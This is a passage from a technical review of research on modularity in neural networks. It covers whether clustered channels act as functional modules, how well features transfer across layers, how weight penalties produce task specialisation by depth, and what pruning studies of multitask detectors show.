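| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 to 1.56 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.97 to 2.12 | 1.00 to 2.67 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.66 to 2.54 | 1.06 to 1.21 | 0.49 to 0.70 | 1.72 to 1.90 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29 to 1.42 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.13 | not reported |

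All the Fisher statistics for importance are above 0.98, so clustering finds highly important groups more often than random selection does. VGG16 is the only network with an effect measure above 1 for all four clustering methods. In the other networks, a few clusters are probably very important and many matter little.

A cluster of channels can be important because every class needs it, so importance alone doesn't make it a functional module. The class column comes closer to the definition. For each cluster, Hod and colleagues measured how much removing it lowered accuracy on each class, then subtracted the smallest drop from the largest to get a range. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy most on cats, by 30 percentage points, and least on ships, by 5, its range is 25 points. A module for one class should have a large range.

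Most clusters did not look like class modules. In VGG16, their ranges were usually smaller than those of random sets. The main exception was the CIFAR-10 network with clusters from the weights of the whole network, which had a Fisher statistic of 2.12. But its effect measure was only 0.41, so most of these clusters had small ranges and a few had very large ones. Those few would be worth testing as class modules.

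The range is a crude measure, though. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy on every class by 80 to 90 points, the range is only 10. If removing it lowers accuracy slightly on most classes and by 40 points on one, the range is about 40. The range also depends only on the two most extreme of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Low values are good evidence against modules for single classes, but not against modules for larger groups, such as all animals.

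For the last column, a program adjusted an image step by step to maximize the whole cluster's response, counting negative values as well as positive ones. If one image can strongly excite all the channels at once, they probably detect related features. By this measure, clusters were clearly more coherent than random sets in VGG16 and also in VGG19, a slightly deeper network, with statistics from 1.87 to 2.23. In the small network, clusters were almost no different from random sets. The researchers also checked whether the networks confidently assigned these images to one class, and again found almost no connection between clusters and classes.

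Part of this coherence follows from the method. If a program groups channels whose activity rises and falls together, an image that activates one will tend to activate the others. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on activity scored 2.34 and 2.67, while those based on weights scored only 1.46 and 1.00. The results for VGG16 and VGG19 are more convincing because their weight clusters scored about as high as their activity clusters, although the program used no images to form the weight clusters.

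### Similar inputs or similar effects

Two channels can be similar because they respond to the same things or because they have the same effect on the output. Suppose channels 1 and 2 respond to vertical strokes and channels 3 and 4 to horizontal ones. Channels 1 and 3 raise the score for the digit 4, and channels 2 and 4 raise the score for the digit 7. Only grouping by effect, which puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, gives functional modules for the two digits, because removing channels 1 and 3 harms the network's ability to recognise a 4 but not a 7.

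Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how often the two approaches agree. They trained more than 300 networks on handwritten digits, all of them fully connected, so the results may not carry over to convolutional filters. For every pair of units in a layer, they computed four kinds of similarity:

- Covariance measures whether the two units' activity varies together across images.
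- Input sensitivity measures whether the same small changes to an image affect both units.
- Output sensitivity measures whether small changes in the two units affect the network's outputs in the same way.
- The loss Hessian measures how much the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the activity of the other.

Lange and colleagues used four measures to compare units. Covariance and input sensitivity measure upstream similarity, which concerns what drives the units. Output sensitivity and the Hessian measure downstream similarity, which concerns how the units affect the result. The researchers used each measure with and without a correction for how strongly individual units vary, which gave eight versions.

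They then searched for the clusters with the highest modularity score *Q*, the score that Béna and Goodman used for links between modules:

*Q* = sum over clusters of (*e* − *a*²).

Here, *e* is the share of all similarity that lies between units inside the cluster, and *a* is the share that belongs to the cluster's units, including their similarity to units elsewhere. The *a*² term is the share expected inside the cluster by chance. Unlike spectral clustering with a fixed number of clusters, this search also determines how many clusters to use. Layers with 64 units rarely had more than six clusters, and untrained networks had about the same number.

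The groups from upstream measures largely agreed with one another, as did those from downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. When the researchers took the clusters from one family and computed *Q* with the similarities from the other, the clusters transferred poorly. The disagreement therefore wasn't just because several groupings can fit the same similarities almost equally well. The same division between upstream and downstream measures appeared in wider and deeper networks.

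Training made upstream measures agree with one another, but much of the agreement among downstream measures existed before training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream measures. In networks with a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, upstream measures agreed moderately with the uncorrected downstream ones.

This matters for the clusters that Hod and colleagues found from activity, since correlation between channels is an upstream measure. Channels in such a cluster can respond to similar things without serving one class, as the tests on VGG16 roughly showed. Researchers should prefer to group channels by their effects, or at least check whether channels grouped by response also have similar effects.

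### Dropout and near-copies

Dropout raised the modularity score *Q* more than any other form of regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, especially for upstream measures. Penalties on large weights had smaller effects. They had expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units.

The reason seems to be redundancy. Since any unit may drop out during training, it helps to have another that carries the same information. Units become near-copies, and a clustering program groups the copies together. Suppose four units form two similar pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between units from different pairs. The total similarity is 3.0, of which 1.8 lies within pairs, so *Q* is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If dropout raises the similarity within pairs to 1 and lowers the similarity between pairs to 0.1, *Q* rises to 0.33. The layer still has the same two groups,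 but each now carries less varied information.

The number of clusters hardly changed with dropout, which supports this explanation. The effect was weaker in wider layers. In networks with five hidden layers, dropout raised upstream modularity most in the early layers and downstream modularity most in the later ones. This is further evidence that the two kinds of measure capture different things.

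Redundancy may also explain some of the importance that Hod and colleagues measured. If a layer has four near-copies of a channel, removing four channels at random will usually leave some copies for the network to use, while removing a cluster that contains all four leaves none. Their CIFAR-10 network was trained with dropout, so redundancy may be why its clusters were important. Four copies of an edge detector that every class uses would be important and coherent, but they wouldn't be a functional module for any class.

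### Training a network to separate its clusters

Even if a network is more clusterable than its shuffled copies, its clusters may interact too much for anyone to study them separately. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured this directly. For a weight matrix whose input and output units have been assigned to *k* clusters, they defined clusterability as

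*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

In the five-channel graph, the squared weights are 16, 16 and 1 for edges inside clusters and 1 and 1 for edges between clusters, so *C* is 33/35 ≈ 0.94. Squaring makes large weights count for much more than small ones.

An ordinary convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 fell far short of this. With only two clusters, *C* was 0.6, so 40% of the squared weight ran between them. Cutting those connections would remove much of each cluster's input. Grouping units by how similarly their weights changed during training worked somewhat better than grouping them by the weights themselves, but *C* still fell as the number of clusters rose.

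Golechha and colleagues compare the 0.6 with 0.5, the value for an arbitrary split into two equal parts. Even this small difference may be overstated, because a program that searches for a good split will usually do better than an arbitrary one, including on random weights, as the 60 arrangements of the small graph show. Running the same search on shuffled weights would give a fairer baseline.

They then trained networks to be clusterable from the start. They assigned the units to four equal groups before training and changed the loss to

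loss = classification error − *λ* × *C*,

with *λ* set to 40. Training now raises *C* as it lowers the error, so weights between groups shrink unless they are very useful for classification. It doesn't matter that the groups are arbitrary, because untrained units have no functions yet and training can give each group whatever function suits it.

The researchers tested whether each group was sufficient for recognising a class by switching off all the others, and whether it was necessary by switching off that group alone. One group in the CIFAR-10 network was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another could recognise ships mostly by itself and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The researchers suggest that ships, aeroplanes and birds share a pointed front. But all three also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, which Csordás and colleagues proposed as the reason their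 own networks confused them.

Groups in the ordinary network also specialised in classes, so Golechha and colleagues conclude that the penalty separated the groups without making them more specialised. Similarly, grouping the weights had almost no effect on class preference in Rossigneux and Haroun's network. Golechha and colleagues also found no specialisation by type of chemistry question in Gemma, a transformer language model, with or without the penalty.

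The clustered network reportedly scored above 95% on every CIFAR-10 class, but that figure may refer to training images. The network had only 271,424 parameters, and the much deeper ResNet-110 that Csordás and colleagues used reached 93% on new images.

The penalty reduced how much of the network each class used. For every class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that made no difference until only a small working circuit remained. These circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The penalty acted on only 1,024 connections between groups, less than 0.4% of the parameters, so removing those connections can't account for the difference, and the rest of the network must have reorganised too. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but a small circuit for trucks can still share most of its weights with the circuit for cars. Measuring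 how much the circuits overlap would show whether the classes had become more separate.

### When a cluster is a functional module

Clustering finds candidate modules, but a cluster counts as a functional module only if someone can name a task that needs it and other tasks that don't. A researcher could cluster the digit network's channels without any labels, remove each cluster in turn, and record the accuracy on digits and colours. If two clusters show a double dissociation, they pass the same test as channels selected for each task. They would be slightly better evidence, because the clustering used no information about the tasks.

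Testing many clusters on many tasks makes it likely that some will appear important by chance. With 16 clusters and ten classes, there are 160 pairs to check. If the clusters were no different from random sets of channels, then for each class, a cluster would have a one-in-20 chance of beating all 19 random sets it is compared with, so about eight pairs would pass by luck. Repeating the test on new images doesn't help much, because a cluster that happens to contain important channels will still contain them. The researcher needs hundreds of random sets per cluster, and should check that networks trained from other seeds produce clusters with similar functions.

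A cluster that passes the test may still be a set of near-copies of one detector. To check, the researcher can put its channels back one at a time. If any single channel restores most of the lost accuracy, the channels are near-copies. The cluster still meets the definition if only one task needs that detector, but it is much simpler than a group of channels that do different parts of a job.

A cluster that fails for every class may be a module for something the labels don't cover, such as blue backgrounds or the texture of fur. The images that activate the cluster most strongly can suggest what that is. The researcher can then build a task around it, such as sorting photographs by background, and train a new head for that task on the frozen trunk. If removing the cluster ruins performance on the new task but not on object recognition, the network has a module that a search based on the original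 labels would have missed.

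## Why earlier layers show less task-specific structure

Most of the results described so far show task-specific structure increasing with depth. In Madan and colleagues' networks, specialisation grew from layer to layer, and the networks that learned which filters to share kept the whole first layer in common. One exception is the masks for addition and multiplication, which overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between.

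At least four things could explain why earlier layers show less task-specific structure, and several may act at once. Different tasks may need the same information about edges, colours and textures. The separate output heads may cause the last layers to specialise by task. Features that matter to only one task may be easier to separate after several layers of processing. Finally, the measurements may make early layers look shared regardless of what the network has learned, in which case early modules could exist undetected.

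### Shared edges, colours and textures

Almost any task with photographs benefits from detecting edges, so these tasks can all use the same edge filters. If this is why earlier layers show less task-specific structure, the early layers of a network trained on task A should work as well for task B as B's own early layers do. If using A's first layer lowered accuracy on B even though both tasks used similar images, that would be evidence against this explanation. Another test would use two tasks that need different low-level features, such as one that needs the angle of stripes and one that needs their colour. If these tasks shared the first layer as fully as two tasks that both need angle, common features couldn't be the reason.

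Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, ran the transfer test. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. Then they took these steps:

1. Copy the first *n* layers of network A into a new network and freeze them.
2. Give the remaining layers random starting weights and train them on B.
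3. As a control, do the same with the first *n* layers of network B.
4. Compare both new networks with the original network B, which named 62.5% of images correctly.

Yosinski and colleagues repeated this for every *n* from 1 to 7. The control matters because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and training new upper layers may not find weights that fit the frozen lower ones. They call this problem fragile co-adaptation. If the original network scores 62%, the control 58% and the network with A's layers 55%, only three of the seven percentage points lost come from features that suit A better than B.

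With one or two copied layers, accuracy hardly changed, whichever network they came from. With three layers from A, accuracy dropped slightly, and with four to seven it dropped more. But the control also lost accuracy in the middle of the network, most with four or five frozen layers, and nearly recovered with six. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and that features specific to A caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, specialisation would have seemed to start much earlier.

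Even the later layers were only partly specific. When the copied layers could keep learning, networks that started with layers from A beat the original network B by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Longer training doesn't explain this, because they also beat controls with equally long training by 1.4 points.

The two tasks were very similar, though. A random split puts six or seven of ImageNet's 13 kinds of cat in each half, so both networks were trained to recognize cats. Features transferred less well when A contained only man-made things and B only natural ones. Each network also took 9.5 days to train, so there were few results for each depth.

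The experiment shows that two tasks can use the same early layers with almost no loss in performance, but not that one network trained on both tasks would share them. Csordás and colleagues' fully connected networks learned separate weights for two sums that could in principle have used the same adder, and a convolutional network might likewise learn separate edge filters for each task.

Later studies suggest that the first layers don't suit every task. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) found that transferability usually rises and then falls with depth, because the first two layers transfer poorly. When those two layers were left out, transferability fell steadily with depth on nine datasets. The paper attributes the first layers' poor transfer to differences between the visual patterns in the original photographs and those in the new dataset. That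 would explain why Yosinski and colleagues didn't see this problem, since both of their tasks used images from the same collection. The best treatment of the upper layers also varies by dataset. According to a survey, *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), some datasets benefit from transferring more layers, while for others it is better to restart whole blocks of layers from random weights.

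*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) examined how a network trained on ImageNet changed when it learned about faces. The lower layers rarely changed beyond adjusting their colours, while some channels in the top convolutional layers came to respond to complete faces. The evidence is pictures of what each channel responds to, so it does not measure how much the layers changed. Together with the poor transfer of first layers, it suggests that edge filters are useful across tasks but that their tuning to a particular set of images may not transfer well.

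### The pull of the heads

The heads can make late layers look specialised even if the trunk has learned nothing, but they may also cause real specialisation. If only the digit head uses a late channel, training adjusts that channel's filter mostly to reduce errors on digits, while it adjusts a first-layer filter to reduce both heads' errors. Specialisation should therefore depend on a layer's distance from the heads rather than from the image.

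To test this, a researcher could train several copies of a 12-layer network with the heads attached after layer 4, 8 or 12. If the tasks share layer 4 just as much when the heads come directly after it as when they come eight layers later, the heads aren't the cause. The researcher could also use one output layer for both tasks and indicate the task through an extra input. If the heads cause the late specialisation, it should then shrink or disappear.

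The overlap between addition and multiplication in the last layer agrees with this prediction, since both operations used the same outputs. But those networks were fully connected or recurrent, and Csordás and colleagues did not compare them with versions that had separate outputs.

### Five arithmetic rules in a fully connected network

Shi and colleagues measured specialisation by layer in a network with separate outputs for each task. Their October 2026 paper describes early layers that share computation and later layers that specialise. Its main network has three fully connected hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 300 units each, so it has no convolutional filters.

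The input is two numbers, *a* and *b*, each written as seven binary digits. The network must compute *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) at once and output the last seven binary digits of each. It has 194,700 weights: 4,200 between the input and the first hidden layer, 90,000 into each of the other two hidden layers, and 10,500 into the outputs.

The researchers scored each weight by removing it, then listed the important weights for each rule. A weight made a rule's list if its score was at or above the 75th percentile for that rule in its layer, and above a tiny minimum that excluded weights with practically no effect. In the first layer, many weights were on the lists for several rules. In deeper layers, more of the weights were on the lists for only one rule or a few.

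Shi and colleagues tested the lists by keeping only one rule's weights and the biases, then dividing the resulting accuracy by that of the full network. The reduced networks kept more of their accuracy on their own rule than on the others. This ratio understates the separation, because accuracy is the share of binary digits that are right, and guessing gets about half of them right. If the full network gets 80% right, guessing alone would give a ratio of 0.63. However, the researchers chose and tested the weights on the same examples, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

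In another experiment, one rule got five times as much weight in training. When the favoured rule was *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*), a reduced network's relative accuracy on its own rule exceeded its average on the other rules by 0.16 to 0.19. The gap was much smaller when the favoured rule was *a*² or *b*². Emphasizing a task in training therefore doesn't reliably give it a more separate set of weights.

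A more demanding test connected the reduced networks to one another without further training. The addition network computed *a* + *b*, and the multiplication network multiplied the result by *a* to give *a*(*a* + *b*). Accuracy was close to or above that of the full network when training had included a strong enough penalty on the weights. Computing *a*² and *ab* separately and adding them also worked. The reduced networks evidently perform operations that work on new inputs, which a list of important weights could not establish.

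The version with digit images also used a fully connected network, which took each pair of images as a flat list of 1,568 pixel values. Keeping one rule's weights had a similar effect in this version. The same image could appear in both the training and the test pairs, and the published scores for each layer come from the task with binary numbers. The digit task therefore provides no direct evidence about early and late convolutional filters.

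### Specialisation by layer, with and without a penalty

For the depth profile, Shi and colleagues used a score that shows how concentrated a weight's importance is. Let *p*<sub>*r*</sub> be the share of the weight's importance that belongs to rule *r*, counting only the rules whose lists include it. With five rules, the score is

*z* = (sum of *p*<sub>*r*</sub>² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

*z* is 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five rules and 1 for a weight that matters to only one rule. If a weight's importance is split evenly between two rules, the sum of squares is 0.5 and *z* is 0.375. A layer's score, *M*, is the average of *z* over its weights, with more important weights counting for more.

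Without a penalty to reduce the number of connections, the median scores after training were 0.278 for the first layer, 0.375 for the second and 0.277 for the third. Specialisation did not rise steadily with depth, and the third layer, next to the separate outputs, was no more specialised than the first.

The slope appeared when the researchers added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. At strength 1, the second and third layers reached 0.440 and 0.481. At strength 5, the third layer rose from 0.516 after 1,000 epochs to 0.883 after 5,000, while the second layer levelled off at intermediate values and the first stayed comparatively low. Doubling the strength to 10 gave 0.874 in the third layer, so the effect had reached its limit. (These strengths follow the scale of the paper's plots, on which 5 means that the penalty enters the loss with a coefficient of 1.)

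Networks trained without the penalty were also deep and had separate heads, yet their late layers did not stand out. This suggests that neither depth nor separate heads is enough to make late layers more task-specific. A squared penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely removes them, also led to much less specialisation in the deeper layers.

The heads could still have an effect through the penalty. If it removes most of the output weights, a unit in the last hidden layer may end up feeding only one rule's outputs, so all 300 weights into that unit affect only that rule's outputs. The change in hidden-layer activity is consistent with this. As the penalty grew, that activity became more similar to activity in the outputs, rising from 0.418 to 0.619 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between examples. A direct test would penalise only the output weights. If the third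 layer still scored near 0.88, sparse heads would be enough to cause the effect. If it stayed near 0.28, the penalty on the hidden weights must be essential.

### Easier separation in later layers

Classes become easier to tell apart as a network processes an image. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) trained linear classifiers on features from different layers of a convolutional network to recognise the 101 classes of Caltech-101, a set of photographs the network had not been trained on. Accuracy was 45.5% with layer 1, 59.9% with layer 2, 70.0% with layer 3, 75.0% with layer 4 and 82.6% with layer 8.

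This fits the idea that late features are easier to assign to particular tasks, but doesn't establish it. The classifier had only one task, and a feature that helps to recognise an object may also help to estimate its size. The explanation holds only if features for different tasks become distinguishable.

Shi and colleagues explain mathematically how this could happen, starting from a simpler problem in which each task's answer is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and only a few features have nonzero weights. Fitting the weights with a penalty on their absolute size can identify exactly those features if their effects are large enough, the noise is small, and the unneeded features are not too similar to the needed ones.

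Only the condition on similarity could depend on depth. Suppose an answer is the sum of two uncorrelated features, and a third feature, which the task doesn't need, has a correlation of *c* with each of them. The penalty can pick out the right two only if *c* is below 0.5. At *c* = 0.6, the unneeded feature has a correlation of 0.85 with the answer, compared with 0.71 for each of the needed features, so the penalty tends to keep the unneeded one. At *c* = 0.2, the unneeded feature correlates only weakly with the answer, and the penalty can remove it.

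Many features in an early layer may overlap in this way, so the penalty can't cleanly assign weights to tasks. It could do so in later layers if they turn the overlapping features into more distinct ones. This would also explain why the slope appears only with both depth and a penalty, and why a squared penalty doesn't produce it.

The proof covers the simpler problem, not the training of a real network. Applying it to a real network requires assuming that the trained network behaves almost like a weighted sum near its final weights, even after many weights are removed at once. There must also be a clear gap between the scores of important and unimportant weights, with the cutoff inside it, and a cutoff at the 75th percentile may not fall there. Shi and colleagues state these limits and call the account a possible interpretation of the depth profile.

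The paper's measurements don't support the simplest version of the theory. If features became more distinct with depth, correlations between units should be weaker in the deeper layers. Instead, the clearest increase in near-zero correlations was in the first hidden layer, at a penalty strength of 1. Under stronger penalties, more correlations in the deeper layers moved to intermediate values. These results don't refute the theory, because it concerns correlations between the effects of weights on the output, which can differ from correlations between units.

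A better test would change how separable the inputs are and keep the rest of the network the same. A researcher could train one new network on the outputs of the fifth layer of a trained convolutional network, and an identical one on the outputs of the first layer, resized to the same dimensions. If separability matters, the first layer of the new network should specialise more when it receives the fifth-layer features. If the first layers of both new networks are shared across tasks to the same degree, the separability explanation fails.

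### How the measure can create a slope

Some measures are defined in a way that favours sharing in the first layer. Rankings by activity are the clearest case, since they depend on the task only through the activity of the input channels. In the first layer, those channels are just the colours of the image. If a measure itself produces the increase in task-specific structure with depth, untrained networks should show the same increase, and the measure should fail to detect modules that are known to exist in early layers.

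One can test the second prediction by training one network only on digits and another only on ink colours, then placing them side by side with no connections between them. Every layer of the combined network is completely divided between the tasks, so a fair measure should give the same score at every depth. If the score still rises towards the heads, the measure accounts for at least part of the slope in ordinary networks, and if the score is flat, that slope needs another explanation.

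The score *M* has a different problem, which is that it depends on the length of the lists. Suppose each of the five lists is a random selection of a fraction *q* of the weights, and all the selected weights are equally important. In a large layer, the expected score is then

*M* = (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>5</sup> − *q*) / (4*q*).

Unrelated lists that each contain a quarter of the weights would score 0.51. The networks trained without a penalty scored lower than that in all three layers, so their rules shared more important weights than unrelated lists would. At penalty strength 1, the lists were still about as long, so the same comparison applies, and the scores of 0.440 and 0.481 are also below 0.51.

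Stronger penalties shortened the lists, because many weights no longer had a measurable effect. Random lists containing 5% of the weights would score 0.88, almost the same as the third layer at strength 5 (0.883). But it may be unfair to include weights that the penalty has already removed in the random lists. If 10% of the weights survived and each list contained half of them, random lists drawn from the surviving weights would score only 0.23, and 0.883 would be strong evidence of specialisation. Comparing each layer's lists with random lists of the same length, drawn from that layer's surviving weights, would show how much of the slope across layers reflects specialisation.

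A weak penalty probably doesn't explain why the first layer stayed shared. The penalty uses the average weight size in each layer, so a single weight in the small first layer incurs about 21 times as much penalty as one in the second or third.

### Object detectors that break the pattern

In *Performance-aware Approximation of Global Channel Pruning for Multitask CNNs*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that damage to early layers harmed some tasks more than others, which suggests that these layers are not equally useful to every task. They wanted to shrink convolutional networks that perform several tasks, such as object detectors, which name each object (classification) and draw a box around it (regression, because the box's position and size are numbers).

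The method goes through the layers one at a time. In each, it switches off a few filters with the smallest weights and checks which task's loss changes most in relative terms. It labels the layer with that task, then removes filters until the task's loss has changed by more than a set limit.

In YOLOv5, a detector, shallow layers were more often sensitive to classification and deep layers to the position of the bounding box. Likewise, in MTI-Net, which labels every pixel of an indoor scene and estimates its distance, shallow layers were more sensitive to labelling and deep layers to distance. In SSD300, an older detector, the most sensitive task varied between layers but was more often classification overall.

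These results are evidence against the idea that early layers are neutral between tasks, but they don't show that those layers contain task-specific modules. If pruning a layer raises classification loss by 6.1% and box loss by 6.0%, the layer gets the same label as one where the increases are 6% and 0%. The labels also depend on which layers the method has already pruned and how large each loss was to begin with. The method tests only the filters with the smallest weights, which may not be the ones that matter most to either task.

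The paper's explanation is hard to follow. Ye and colleagues argue that shallow layers are robust for locating objects because their filters extract the spatial detail that helps with this task. But they also warn that removing shallow channels from a classifier harms a detector built on it, because the detector needs spatial detail to place its boxes. This second argument suggests that shallow layers should be sensitive for locating objects. The measurements may still be right, and could reflect redundancy. If many shallow filters carry the same spatial detail, losing a few does little harm.

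Another of their experiments suggests that sharing can be one-sided. They trained one copy of MTI-Net only on labelling and another only on distance, pruned both, then trained each further on both tasks.

| Network | Labelling score (higher is better) | Distance error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, both tasks | 38.5 | 0.592 |
| Pruned for labelling | 37.8 | 0.596 |
| Pruned for distance | 34.6 | 0.632 |

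The network pruned to keep the filters for labelling performed both tasks almost as well as the original. The network pruned for distance did worse than the first on both tasks. It also lost more of its weights (24.4% against 17.8%), which may explain part of the gap. Still, if each task had relied on its own filters, we would expect the network pruned for distance to be better at distance.

Ye and colleagues also removed more filters from the deep layers of SSD300 than from the shallow ones. This suggests that the deep layers had more filters than this dataset required. It doesn't show that they are less specialised, because a layer can have many spare filters while the rest are divided between tasks.

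To measure how task-specific each layer is, a researcher could remove the same fraction of randomly chosen filters from one layer at a time, repeat this many times and report the change in each task's loss. The ratio of the changes for two tasks would show how strongly the layer favours one over the other.

### Why a changing layer isn't necessarily a specialised one

Later layers often change more during training than earlier ones, and it is tempting to treat this as further evidence that they specialise. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, measured the change in each layer from one epoch to the next as

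(sum of |*w*<sub>*t*</sub> − *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>|) / (sum of |*w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>|),

where *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is a weight's value after epoch *t*. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on four sets of images for 150 epochs, with five seeds each.

Deeper layers generally changed more, but this trend did not always continue to the last layers. In ResNet-18, the third and fourth of the four blocks changed by similar amounts on CIFAR-10. The fourth changed more than the third on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, and less than the third on handwritten digits. In VGG-19, the later layers changed least on digits and clothes. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that easy tasks don't need the full capacity of the last layers.

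Each of these networks learned a single task, so the measure can't show whether a layer divides its weights between tasks. A weight that grows from 0.1 to 0.5 during training on two tasks has changed a lot, but it isn't specific to either task if both depend on it. Another weight may keep its random starting value and still matter only for the digit task, because only the digit head uses the channel it feeds.

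The measure also counts changes that later cancel out. A weight that alternates between 1.0 and 1.1 changes by about 10% every epoch, even if it ends where it began. This could matter here because the learning rate stayed constant throughout, so nothing made the weights settle completely.

A layer's function may stay much the same even after a lasting change in its weights. *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting* (2023) describes a case in which the early layers transferred to a new task with no loss of accuracy, although the first layer's weights differed by a cosine distance of about 0.6. A cosine distance of 0 means that two weight vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are unrelated.

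*Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025) tested the same point within one training run. The researchers joined the upper layers of a ResNet-20 from epoch 300 to lower layers from later epochs, up to epoch 500. The combined network still classified over 98% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so the upper layers could use the output of later lower layers they had not been trained with.

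A researcher could separate weight change from specialisation by saving a two-task network at regular intervals and computing two curves for every layer: the distance of its weights from their starting values, and the difference in their importance to the two tasks. Shi and colleagues' fully connected networks provide only the second curve. At strength 10, the third layer scored 0.731 after 1,000 of the 5,000 epochs, so most of its specialisation came early in training. At strength 5, much of it came later. Without the first curve, it is unclear whether the weights moved most at the same time.
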